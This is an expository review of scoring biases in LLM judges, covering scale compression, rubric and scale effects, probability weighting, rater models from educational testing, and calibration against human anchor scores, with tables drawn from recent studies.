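The clearest way to test whether a model favors certain numbers is to ask for numbers without giving it any text to grade. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five open models for random numbers within the range of a grading scale. Llama preferred the highest numbers, Gemma the lowest and highest, and Qwen and Mistral usually 1. These preferences are response styles by definition, because the models had nothing to rate. But they don't explain all bunching.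 When the same models graded the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4, four of the five mostly gave a 3, while people most often gave a 4. Those four models had shown little preference for 3 in the random-number test.

### Examples, wording and rubric order

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the compression in GPT-5's clock scores by putting 30 scored drawings in the prompt, five for each score, in case the model had no clear standard for a 0 or a 5. Separately, they took out the medical wording, in case the model gives cautious scores when a task resembles a diagnosis.

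| | Average error | Within one point | True 0s scored 0 | True 5s scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical wording | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a lot at the top and little at the bottom. An aversion to extreme scores should have eased at both ends or at neither, so part of the problem at the top was probably that GPT-5 lacked the human scorers' standard for a top score. Removing the medical wording also affected only the top, where 5s became rarer. The new prompt cast the model as "an image quality assessment expert", which may have led it to judge a shaky hand-drawn clock more strictly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to the models and not a product of the prompt. The tendency did persist through both changes, but the share of correct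 5s ranged from 5% to 52% depending on the prompt.

Small changes to a text judge's rubric alter many individual scores without making them much better or worse. On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human scores, Li, Dou and colleagues listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5. This changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's, but their rank correlations with the human scores rose by less than 0.02. Using letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores and using Roman numerals changed 17%, again with almost no effect on the correlation. The judges wrote feedback before each score, so any edit to the prompt could have changed the feedback and then the score. Without a control that makes an irrelevant edit, it is hard to tell how many of the changes were due to the order or the labels.

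Scored examples have a stronger influence. When the prompt contained one reference answer labelled with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give the answer they were grading the same score. A reference answer with full marks didn't have this effect and produced some of the best agreement with people. Examples in a judge's prompt should therefore either cover every score level, as in the clock study, or show only an answer with full marks.

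### Changing the scale

The choice of scale matters, but studies disagree about which is best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models agreed best with the students on 0–5 and worst on 0–10, although the best scale differed between benchmarks. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, compared five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each range was best at least once. Unusual numbering can reduce agreement with human scores. In Fujinuma's experiment, the rank correlation between Qwen 2.5 14B and human scores was 0.47 on the 1–5 scale and 0.31 on the 2–6 scale. Llama 3.1 8B, however, did best on 3–7.

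The most thorough comparison with recent models is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), published in October. It crossed four scales with three levels of prompt detail and tested all 12 designs on ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. The researchers converted every rating to a 1–7 scale to compare it with the average rating of 10 to 15 people.

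| Scale | Average error, sentiment | Average error, toxicity | Average size of bias, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The scale from −3 to 3 made the judges overrate toxicity. A harmless sentence should get −3 on this scale, but 0 naturally suggests "no toxicity", and a 0 converts to a 4 on the scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. More detailed prompts, which spelled out what each number meant, reduced the problem. They also cut the average error on toxicity from 0.68 to 0.50, though they made little difference to sentiment.

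The finer scales look more accurate mostly because they require less rounding. The average of ten people's ratings is usually a fraction, and a judge limited to whole numbers has to round. If the errors are roughly normal, rounding to whole points would raise an average error of 0.33 to about 0.40, and the observed error on the 1–7 scale was 0.41. For toxicity, rounding would raise the error from 0.54 to 0.59, compared with an observed 0.61. The models apparently judged the sentences about equally well on both kinds of scale.

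Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most judges reliable, partly because the judges' average bias was only 0.11 points. That figure can't rule out compression, because a judge that overrates the lowest items and underrates the highest by the same amount has no average bias. Averaging three judges based on different models cut the bias by more than a third, because some models rate too high and others too low, but it wouldn't remove compression that all three share.

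### Probability-weighted scores

Rounding is avoidable when a researcher can see the probabilities behind a judge's answer. Instead of taking the most likely score, the researcher averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

A judge might give one answer a probability of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5, and another answer 0.95 for a 4 and 0.05 for a 5. The usual method records the most likely score, which is 4 for both. Weighting the scores by their probabilities gives the first answer 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 and the second 4.05, so the first ranks higher. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a general proof that weighted scores can differ where the most likely scores are the same. But weighting also loses information, because a judge that puts all its probability on 4 and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both produce a 4.0.

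Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the method on pairs of answers where people had said which was better. The weighted score identified the better answer more accurately than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard collection of such pairs, the judges scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9. Using the weighted score raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

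Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score in 17% of the pairs, and a tie counts as half right. The better answer had the higher weighted score in 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, with ties in 35% of the pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 points out of 7.1. So weighting fixes one problem with bunching, that answers of different quality receive the same score. Liu and colleagues also found that weighted scores usually rank answers better than single scores do. Their comparison leaves out runs in which a judge gave everything the same score, because a rank correlation is then undefined, but weighting could help most in those runs.

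Weighting scores by their probabilities helps less when the judge reasons before it scores, because the reasoning usually settles the verdict and leaves nearly all the probability on one number. For GPT-4o, an explanation before the score reduced the standard deviation of the score probabilities from 10% to 4% of the scale's length, and the gain from weighting fell from 4.0 to 2.3 points. Where a model's probabilities aren't available, a researcher can run it several times and average the scores, but averaging doesn't correct a tendency to give the same score too often. The translation judges' scores bunched around 8 even though each was already an average of ten runs.

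Weighting doesn't restore scores at the ends of the scale either. A weighted score can reach 5 only if the judge puts all its probability on 5. With 0.6 on 5 and 0.4 on 4, the most likely score is 5, but the weighted score is 4.6. For the clock drawings, weighting might have ranked the true 0s below the true 1s more often, but it would have raised any correct 0 unless GPT-5 put all its probability on 0.

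A habit that is already in the probabilities also carries over into their average. Asato and colleagues try to remove it by dividing it out. If $q_k$ is the probability that the judge gives the number $k$ when asked for a random one, and $K$ is the number of points on the scale, the corrected probabilities are

$$\tilde p_k \propto p_k \left(\frac{1/K}{q_k}\right)^{\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the correction. Suppose that the judge in the first example says 4 in 40% of its random answers and 5 in 10%. At full strength ($\lambda = 1$), its 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.27 and 0.73, and the weighted score rises from 4.4 to 4.7.

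The random-number prompts worked best when they included the instructions for the grading task. With these prompts, the correction raised the five judges' average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for the similarity of sentence pairs. Most of the gain on sentence pairs came from Llama, which improved from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four judges gained about 0.02 on average. For helpfulness, where the judges overused 3, the average correlation hardly changed (0.13 to 0.14). The judges had shown little preference for 3 in the random-number test, so the correction made that score even more probable. The method also requires some human scoring, since Asato and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each task using examples that people had scored.

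## What do rater models from educational testing show about judges?

An essay's mark depends partly on which examiner reads it. Testing agencies separate the examiner's strictness from the essay's quality with the many-facet Rasch model, an item response theory (IRT) model that John Linacre published in 1989. Researchers can apply the same model to LLM judges, because these judges also give scores on a fixed scale.

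### One step at a time

The model treats a score as a series of steps. For a rater choosing between two adjacent scores, $k-1$ and $k$, it gives the log-odds of the higher one:

$$\log\frac{P(x_{nij}=k)}{P(x_{nij}=k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of object $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$ (how hard it is to score well on), $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for score $k$, which sets how hard that step is. A rater with positive severity gives lower scores. All four terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds.

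Suppose the object, criterion and threshold together give log-odds of 1 for the higher score. For a rater with severity 0, the odds are $e^1$, or 2.7 to 1, so the rater chooses the higher score 73% of the time. For a rater with severity 1, the log-odds fall to 0, so the rater chooses it 50% of the time.

Severity makes every step up the scale harder by the same amount, but other rating habits don't. In the table, four invented judges score a strong answer (quality 2) and a weak one (quality −2) on a five-point scale. The criterion has difficulty 0, and every judge except the third has thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

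| Judge | Strong answer, average score | Strong answer, share of 5s | Weak answer, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.48 | 57% | 1.52 |
| Severity of 1 | 3.87 | 26% | 1.21 |
| Thresholds twice as far apart | 3.98 | 21% | 2.02 |
| Half as responsive to quality | 4.16 | 44% | 1.84 |

The third judge has a central tendency. It scores the strong answer almost as low as the severe judge does, but it scores the weak answer too high. The standard model has no term for this pattern. It would estimate the judge's severity at about 0, or neutral, because the two errors cancel. The model needs separate thresholds for each judge to represent central tendency, and it needs a slope, a number that multiplies the whole right-hand side of the formula, to represent the fourth judge. A judge that gives middling scores under uncertainty would have both more widely spaced thresholds and a flatter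 slope. This behavior is one explanation for GPT-5's compressed clock scores.

In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) give each rater both a severity and a consistency parameter, because they consider the standard assumption that all raters are equally consistent unrealistic in many settings. They applied their model only to human raters.

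Sometimes one severity number per judge is enough to correct the ratings. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive domains, uses five judges whose leniency differs by up to 1.10 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 75%. The judges still rank the tested models almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). After the correction, a single judge places a new model within three ranks of where the whole panel would.

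### Nine models on a human scale

Hate speech is a harder test, because people disagree about it and the questions range from mild to grave. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items. The mildest items cover a comment's sentiment and respectfulness, and the gravest cover whether it dehumanizes a group, calls for violence against it or calls for mass killing. Higher scores mean more hateful, so a severe rater in this study is *less* ready to see hate.

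Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 5,990 of the comments. A scale built from the models' ratings alone ordered the comments almost as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the three most severe items lie much further apart on the models' scale than on the human scale, and a comment has to be more hateful before a model endorses them.

To compare the models with people directly, Sachdeva and Boudol took 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at their human values, and estimated only the models' severity and thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they were more likely to rate a comment as hateful. GPT-5.4 was closest to people, with a severity of −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, with a severity below −1. Compared with a rater whose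 severity is 0, GPT-5.4 has 1.2 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers, and Llama has more than three times.

Across a larger set of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, so more capable models tended to be less likely to rate text as hateful. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, but the uncertainty is really larger because many of the models come from the same few developers. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest newer training methods, reasoning or more nuanced judgment as explanations, but the correlation can't distinguish between them.

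A model's overall severity also averages out opposite tendencies on different items. All nine models were readier to apply the label "hate speech" than their overall severity predicts, but they were generally less ready to endorse the three gravest items. For example, when a comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language, 65% of people but only 22% of the models found it dehumanizing. The models seem to read the grave items literally and the general label broadly. Subtracting a model's overall severity would therefore correct the "hate speech" item too little and the violence item too much.

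### Question order and target groups

A model's severity also depends on its prompt, including the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, so that the question about mass killing came first, most models became more severe. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models. It divided the odds of the more hateful answer by 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and by 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B, the latter enough to lower a 73% chance of that answer to 60%. Asking one question per prompt moved MiniMax's severity estimate from −0.40 to −1.03, though most other models' estimates changed by less than 0.2.

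Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for the group that a comment targets. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 deviated significantly from the model's overall severity. All nine models had a lower threshold than usual for rating comments about Muslims as hateful, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the threshold was lower than usual in the less capable models and generally higher in the more capable ones.

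These are deviations from a human scale, and the human ratings may also depend on the target group. Earlier work found that people rate comments differently when the comments target a group they identify with. So the analysis shows that models rate comments about some groups differently than people do, but not which of the two is biased.

### Thresholds out of order

On a rating scale that works as intended, each step up is harder than the one before, so the thresholds rise. Under the model, an object at 0 on a three-point scale with thresholds of −1 and 1 has a 58% probability of getting the middle score. If the thresholds are swapped, that probability falls to 16%, and the middle score is not the most likely one for any object.

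In the nine models' ratings, the thresholds rose in order for four items: sentiment, respect, humiliation and whether the comment attacks or defends the group. They had no general order for the three gravest items, violence, dehumanization and mass killing, but the models still agreed well with one another on the first two. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.758 for the models and 0.697 for people on violence, and 0.723 for the models and 0.553 for people on dehumanization. Mass killing was the only item on which the models agreed less than people did (0.547 against 0.640). Thresholds can be disordered even when raters agree, because most comments either call for violence or don't. Raters who read a comment the same way then choose the same end of the scale and rarely use the middle options.

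The disorder probably comes from offering five options for what is really a yes/no question, rather than from extreme responding, because the human ratings had a similar problem. The human scale works only with merged answer options on eight of the ten items, and it reduces violence and genocide to two options each. Merging options fixes the problem, so the judge needs no correction.

### A slope for each version of a prompt

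The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, includes the slopes and individual thresholds that the standard Rasch model lacks. It gives the probability that object $j$ receives a score of at least $k$. In a common application to judges, $p$ stands for a version of the judging prompt:

$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_p(\theta_j-b_{pk})}}$$

In this model, the judge's impression of an object equals the object's quality $\theta_j$ plus some noise, and the judge reports the score whose band contains that impression. The thresholds $b_{pk}$ are the edges of the bands, and a steeper slope $a_p$ means less noise. An object whose quality is half a unit above the threshold for a 4 gets a 4 or higher 73% of the time if the slope is 2, but only 56% if the slope is 0.5.

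Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the model to test whether trivial edits to a prompt affect a judge. Seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored summaries, dialogues, assistant responses and images using an original prompt and three variants with misspelled words, extra line breaks or synonyms. The model gives each version of the prompt its own slope and thresholds, but uses one estimate of each object's quality across all four.

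The first diagnostic is how much quality varies among objects with the same score, and whether that spread changes from one variant to another. Choi and colleagues accept a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of up to 0.10 for the spread across variants. The second diagnostic is marginal reliability, the share of the variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error. It should be at least 0.7.

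No judge passed both tests on every criterion. Text judging was usually moderately sensitive to the prompt, with relative changes mostly below 0.30. Image judging was more sensitive, with Gemini's relative change at 1 or higher on all six image criteria. Image judging also had high reliability, at 0.80 to 0.96. This is possible because a judge can rank images precisely with each prompt and still use the scale differently after a typo. In follow-up tests on dialogues, more detailed instructions reduced prompt sensitivity. Replacing three-point scales with five-point ones raised reliability to at least 0.90, but a finer scale carries more information per score, so this doesn't show that the judges became more accurate.

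High reliability in this design shows only that a judge gives consistent ratings across four nearly identical prompts. If the judge overrates the same summary every time, the overrating raises the rater model's estimate of that summary's quality.

Choi and colleagues therefore also compare the judges with people and distinguish two kinds of failure. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's quality estimates rose with the human scores, though at different rates, a mismatch that rescaling could correct. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates rose and fell irregularly, and raw scores hardly correlated with people's. The judges seem to have measured something other than what people rated, and rescaling cannot fix that.

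Another of their results may reflect a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. In nearly every comparison, the distance in estimated quality between objects with the highest score and objects with the lowest was larger for judges than for people. They take this to mean that judges perceive a broader range of quality, but using the end scores less often would have the same effect. If people give the top score to the best 20% of objects and the bottom score to the worst 20%, typical objects in the two groups lie 2.6 standard deviations apart. For a judge that uses each end for only 5% of objects, the distance is 3.9, or 1.5 times as large, even if it perceives quality exactly as people do.

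The prompts may also have caused unusual scale use. The summary prompt, as printed in the study, specifies a rating from 1 to 3 and then a number from 1 to 5. The graded response model also can't reveal the kind of threshold disorder that Sachdeva and Boudol found, because it forces thresholds into order.

### Which cases are hard to judge

Judges and people can agree on average quality but struggle with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* using SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries scored for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to scores from eight human raters and another to scores from 17 open language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters.

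The two estimates of a summary's quality correlated at 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues compared only the three expert raters with the seven largest judges. They also measured the average distance between the actual scores and those the fitted model predicted, which they called "residual hardness". On this measure, people and judges correlated at only 0.15. For consistency, 75% of cases counted as hard for judges and 51% for people, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. This is probably because small models have difficulty checking a summary's facts against an article, while people differ in what they consider coherent.

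The low correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how well two halves of the human panel would agree on which cases are hard. With only eight raters, or three in the expert comparison, much of the hardness measure may be noise. The distances also tend to shrink near the ends of the scale, where the model predicts little variation. If judges and people used different parts of the scale, they would appear to find different cases hard for that reason alone. Cong and colleagues got similar results when they fitted one model to both panels, but using a shared model wouldn't remove either problem.

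### Estimating bias and quality together

Severity is only one of several known judge biases. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose a model that estimates several of them along with the quality of the systems being judged. When judge $r$ compares systems A and B, the log-odds that A wins are

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma + \lambda_{A,r} - \lambda_{B,r}$$

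where $\gamma$ is the advantage of the first position and $\lambda$ is the judge's affinity for a system, such as one from its own developer. They add a term for the length of the answer. Numerical scores enter through a many-facet Rasch model with the same $\theta$, so systems with only one kind of data can appear in the same ranking.

Katoch and colleagues applied the model to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 54% of otherwise even comparisons, and an answer from a model in the judge's own family would win 60%. The interval for position bias includes zero and the estimate of own-family preference has no interval, although the study presents all the biases as confirmed. Correcting for the biases reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of systems.

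The affinity estimate is the most doubtful. If GPT-4 is the only judge, favoritism toward OpenAI's systems and those systems actually being better would both raise their win rates, and the data can't separate the two. Removing favoritism should also lower the estimates for systems from the judge's own family, but the study reports that the correction raised them. In simulations, the corrected model usually recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than simple win rates did. This result applies to judges with the biases the model includes, and real judges may have others.

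*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the graded response model to combine scores from several judges, each with its own slope and thresholds. The method needs no human scores. Judges whose scores follow the quality inferred from the whole panel's scores get steeper slopes and more weight. With a panel of five, the correlation with human ratings was 0.556 on news summaries and 0.705 on dialogues, compared with 0.521 and 0.672 for a simple average.

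Most of that gain came from weighting the judges differently. With equal weights, the fitted model improved on the simple average by only 0.012 on summaries and not at all on dialogues, so correcting the judges' use of the scale made little difference. This is expected when every judge scores every object, because a constant severity then hardly affects the ranking. Severity matters more when different judges score different objects, or when a score has to reach a fixed cutoff. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), for example, the severity of 12 judges spanned 219 points on an essay scale from 0 to 1,000.

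### A bias that every judge shares

Without an outside reference, a rater model can estimate a judge's severity only relative to the other judges. If every judge on a panel is one logit too lenient, the many-facet model can add one logit to the quality of every object, leave all the severities at 0 and predict exactly the same scores. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine models were readier than the median person to rate comments as hateful, which they could detect only because the comment scores came from people.

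Ahn's weights have a similar limitation, because they are higher for judges that agree with other judges. If most of a panel shared a mistake, a judge that agreed with people would get less weight. This doesn't seem to have happened much in Ahn's data, where the weights of 14 judges correlated with their agreement with people at 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the benchmark.

Shared errors also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of $n$ equally accurate judges have a correlation of $r$, their average is as precise as that of

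$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.44. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) puts the correlation at 0.94 or higher on one benchmark for juries made up only of Qwen3, so nine such jurors would be worth barely more than one. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent.

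Agreement within a panel of judges can't reveal these errors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, while people's ratings correlated with it at only 0.44. The LLM judges apparently treated length and verbosity as nearly the same thing, and only the comparison with people's ratings showed this.

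The outside reference must not share the judges' bias either. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much bias they share. The method is still unproven in practice, because every real panel in the study failed a preliminary check of the estimator's assumptions.

### What a reliability coefficient measures

Developers without human scores may turn to reliability coefficients, which need only the judge's verdicts. Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that such a coefficient can reflect the material being graded more than the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions so that each of ten checklist points was definitely present or absent. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked every point and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts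 were wrong.

KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no items, was 0.5223 for these verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A value of 0.52 here is therefore not a sign of an unreliable judge, since a perfect judge would get almost the same value.

The value is low because the checklist points in Zhu's answers were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.098. With ten points, the alpha formula quoted earlier gives 0.52. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all answers were about equally complete, to 0.68, when some were nearly complete and others nearly empty.

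A judge's errors can even raise the coefficient. Random errors at Haiku's rate would have lowered it to 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered within certain answers and questions, which brought it back up to 0.52. Nearly all of the errors were also in the same direction. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. The coefficient does not reveal this strong directional response bias.

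Two statistics for pass/fail decisions have similar problems. When an answer needed between four and seven points to pass, Haiku made the correct decision 90% to 96% of the time. The dependability index, which is easily mistaken for that accuracy, was between 0.52 and 0.74, and no higher than 0.68 even for the correct verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was only 0.75 to 0.85 for the correct verdicts, because it treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set and counts the sampling as error.

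Zhu also objects to Choi and colleagues' view that a model with a marginal reliability below 0.7 is basically unfit for judging. Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating the understandability of dialogue responses, although the same models did much better on most other criteria. If nearly all the responses were understandable, even a perfect judge would have had low reliability.

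Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient next to its value for the correct scores, along with how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. The experiment used only one judge, and its task was easier than most real grading because the checklist points appeared word for word in the answers. Even so, the error rates were more useful than any of the coefficients. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. But a developer needs correct scores for at least part of the material to calculate these rates.

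## Can a set of human scores correct a judge?

An anchor set is a sample of material that trusted people have scored. If the judge scores the same sample, a developer can measure how far its scores are from the human ones and use the difference to correct the judge's other scores. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, tested how well this works for essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data.

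### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. These were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and came from online correction platforms. Each had one human score, with no record of who gave it. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from a 2012 automated-scoring competition. Two trained raters had scored each English essay.

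On ENEM's 0–1,000 scale, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chooses a judge by correlation won't learn how severely it scores.

All the judges scored the English essays lower than the trained raters did. Their averages spread over 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the two trained raters never differed by more than 1%. (Eleven judges will naturally spread more widely than two people, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among judges.)

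A judge's severity also depends on the rubric. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed the order considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved some judges by as much as 0.79 human standard deviations. An offset measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

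The judges seemed to compress the Portuguese scores too. On average, they scored the fifth of essays with the lowest human scores 62 points above those scores, and the fifth with the highest 216 points below. Part of this is an artifact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that people scored too generously. Sunkavalli avoided this artifact on the English essays by using one rater's scores to group them and comparing the judges with the other rater. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent in one and reversed in the last.

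### Version changes, rankings and halo

Every change of version that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average ENEM score by more than chance could explain:

| Old version | New version | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

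Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift. A developer who monitors agreement therefore has some chance of noticing an update.

A second prediction, that correcting for severity would change the judges' ranking by agreement, also failed. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but none by more than chance would produce. Smaller reversals remain possible, because the test could detect only those larger than about 0.11. All twelve judges had agreement scores between 0.18 and 0.38.

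The results conflict on whether judges show more halo than human raters, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. In the planned comparison, judges showed more halo than trained raters, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the raters English ones. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits, the median judge showed less halo than either rater in both essay sets. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when he analysed them with the judges. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved halo in six cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

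### An offset, a line or a curve

The simplest correction adds the average difference between the human scores and the judge's scores to every score. This offset needs only one estimate.

A straight line also corrects the spread. It predicts the human score $h$ from the judge's score $j$:

$$h = \alpha + \beta j$$

A judge that compresses its scores needs a slope $\beta$ above 1 to stretch them out again. In this formula, a slope well below 1 means that the judge exaggerates differences or is noisy, although Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes it as the sign of compression. Morandi advises developers to fix the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores when the slope falls below about 0.3, and that advice still holds.

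Isotonic regression fits a monotone curve, which can bend but never falls. A developer takes the average human score at each judge score and merges neighbouring scores wherever the averages are out of order. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the average corrected score on the anchor set then equals the average human score.

Suppose people gave five essays scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. The table shows the average error of four invented judges before and after each correction.

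| Judge | Its five scores | Uncorrected | Offset | Line | Monotone curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bunched near the top | 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gives two essays the same score | 1, 3, 6, 6, 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The offset corrects severity, and the line corrects both severity and compression. The curve also corrects uneven bunching, but it looks better here than it would in practice because it is fitted and tested on the same essays.

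None of the three corrections can help the last judge. Each turns a judge's score into a new score, so two essays with the same original score also get the same corrected score. Only more information about the essays could separate them. For example, *Causal Judge Evaluation* adds response length to the calibration, which improved its rankings.

In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) confirmed this limit on real data. They compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets and four judges, including GPT-5. Fourteen methods significantly improved on the uncorrected scores, but the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

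Fitting a curve to human scores can even compress a judge's scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models scored diagnoses more harshly than expert panels did. A monotone curve fitted to 330 panel scores removed the average difference. But the curve raised all the jury's scores, and the scale stopped at 5, so the corrected scores covered a narrower range.

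### What the corrections did for the essays

Sunkavalli added a test of these remedies after the planned analyses. For each judge, he fitted the corrections on up to 100 anchor essays and applied them to 400 others. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, averaged over judges. The last two columns give false fails and false passes, as shares of all essays, when Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges, decided which essays reached 600 points.

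| Correction, 100 anchors | Error in points | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Line | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Percentile mapping | 178 | 14% | 14% |

With ten anchor essays, the offset cut the error from 191 to 167, about three quarters of the improvement that 100 anchors gave. With 30 anchors the error was 162, so 30 to 100 essays are enough to get most of the improvement an offset can give.

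Nova Lite was still a poor judge after the correction. It misclassified 26% of essays, down from 57%, and an increase in false passes offset part of the drop in false fails. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

Calibration worked better for averages. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good groups of students, the second group would have appeared 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average and kept it within about 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases.

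Percentile mapping, which gives each judge score the human score at the same percentile, did worst of the three corrections in Sunkavalli's study but ranked first in Subasic and colleagues' comparison. Subasic and colleagues judged corrections by how well they matched the overall distribution of human scores, which percentile mapping does by design, while Sunkavalli measured the error on individual essays.

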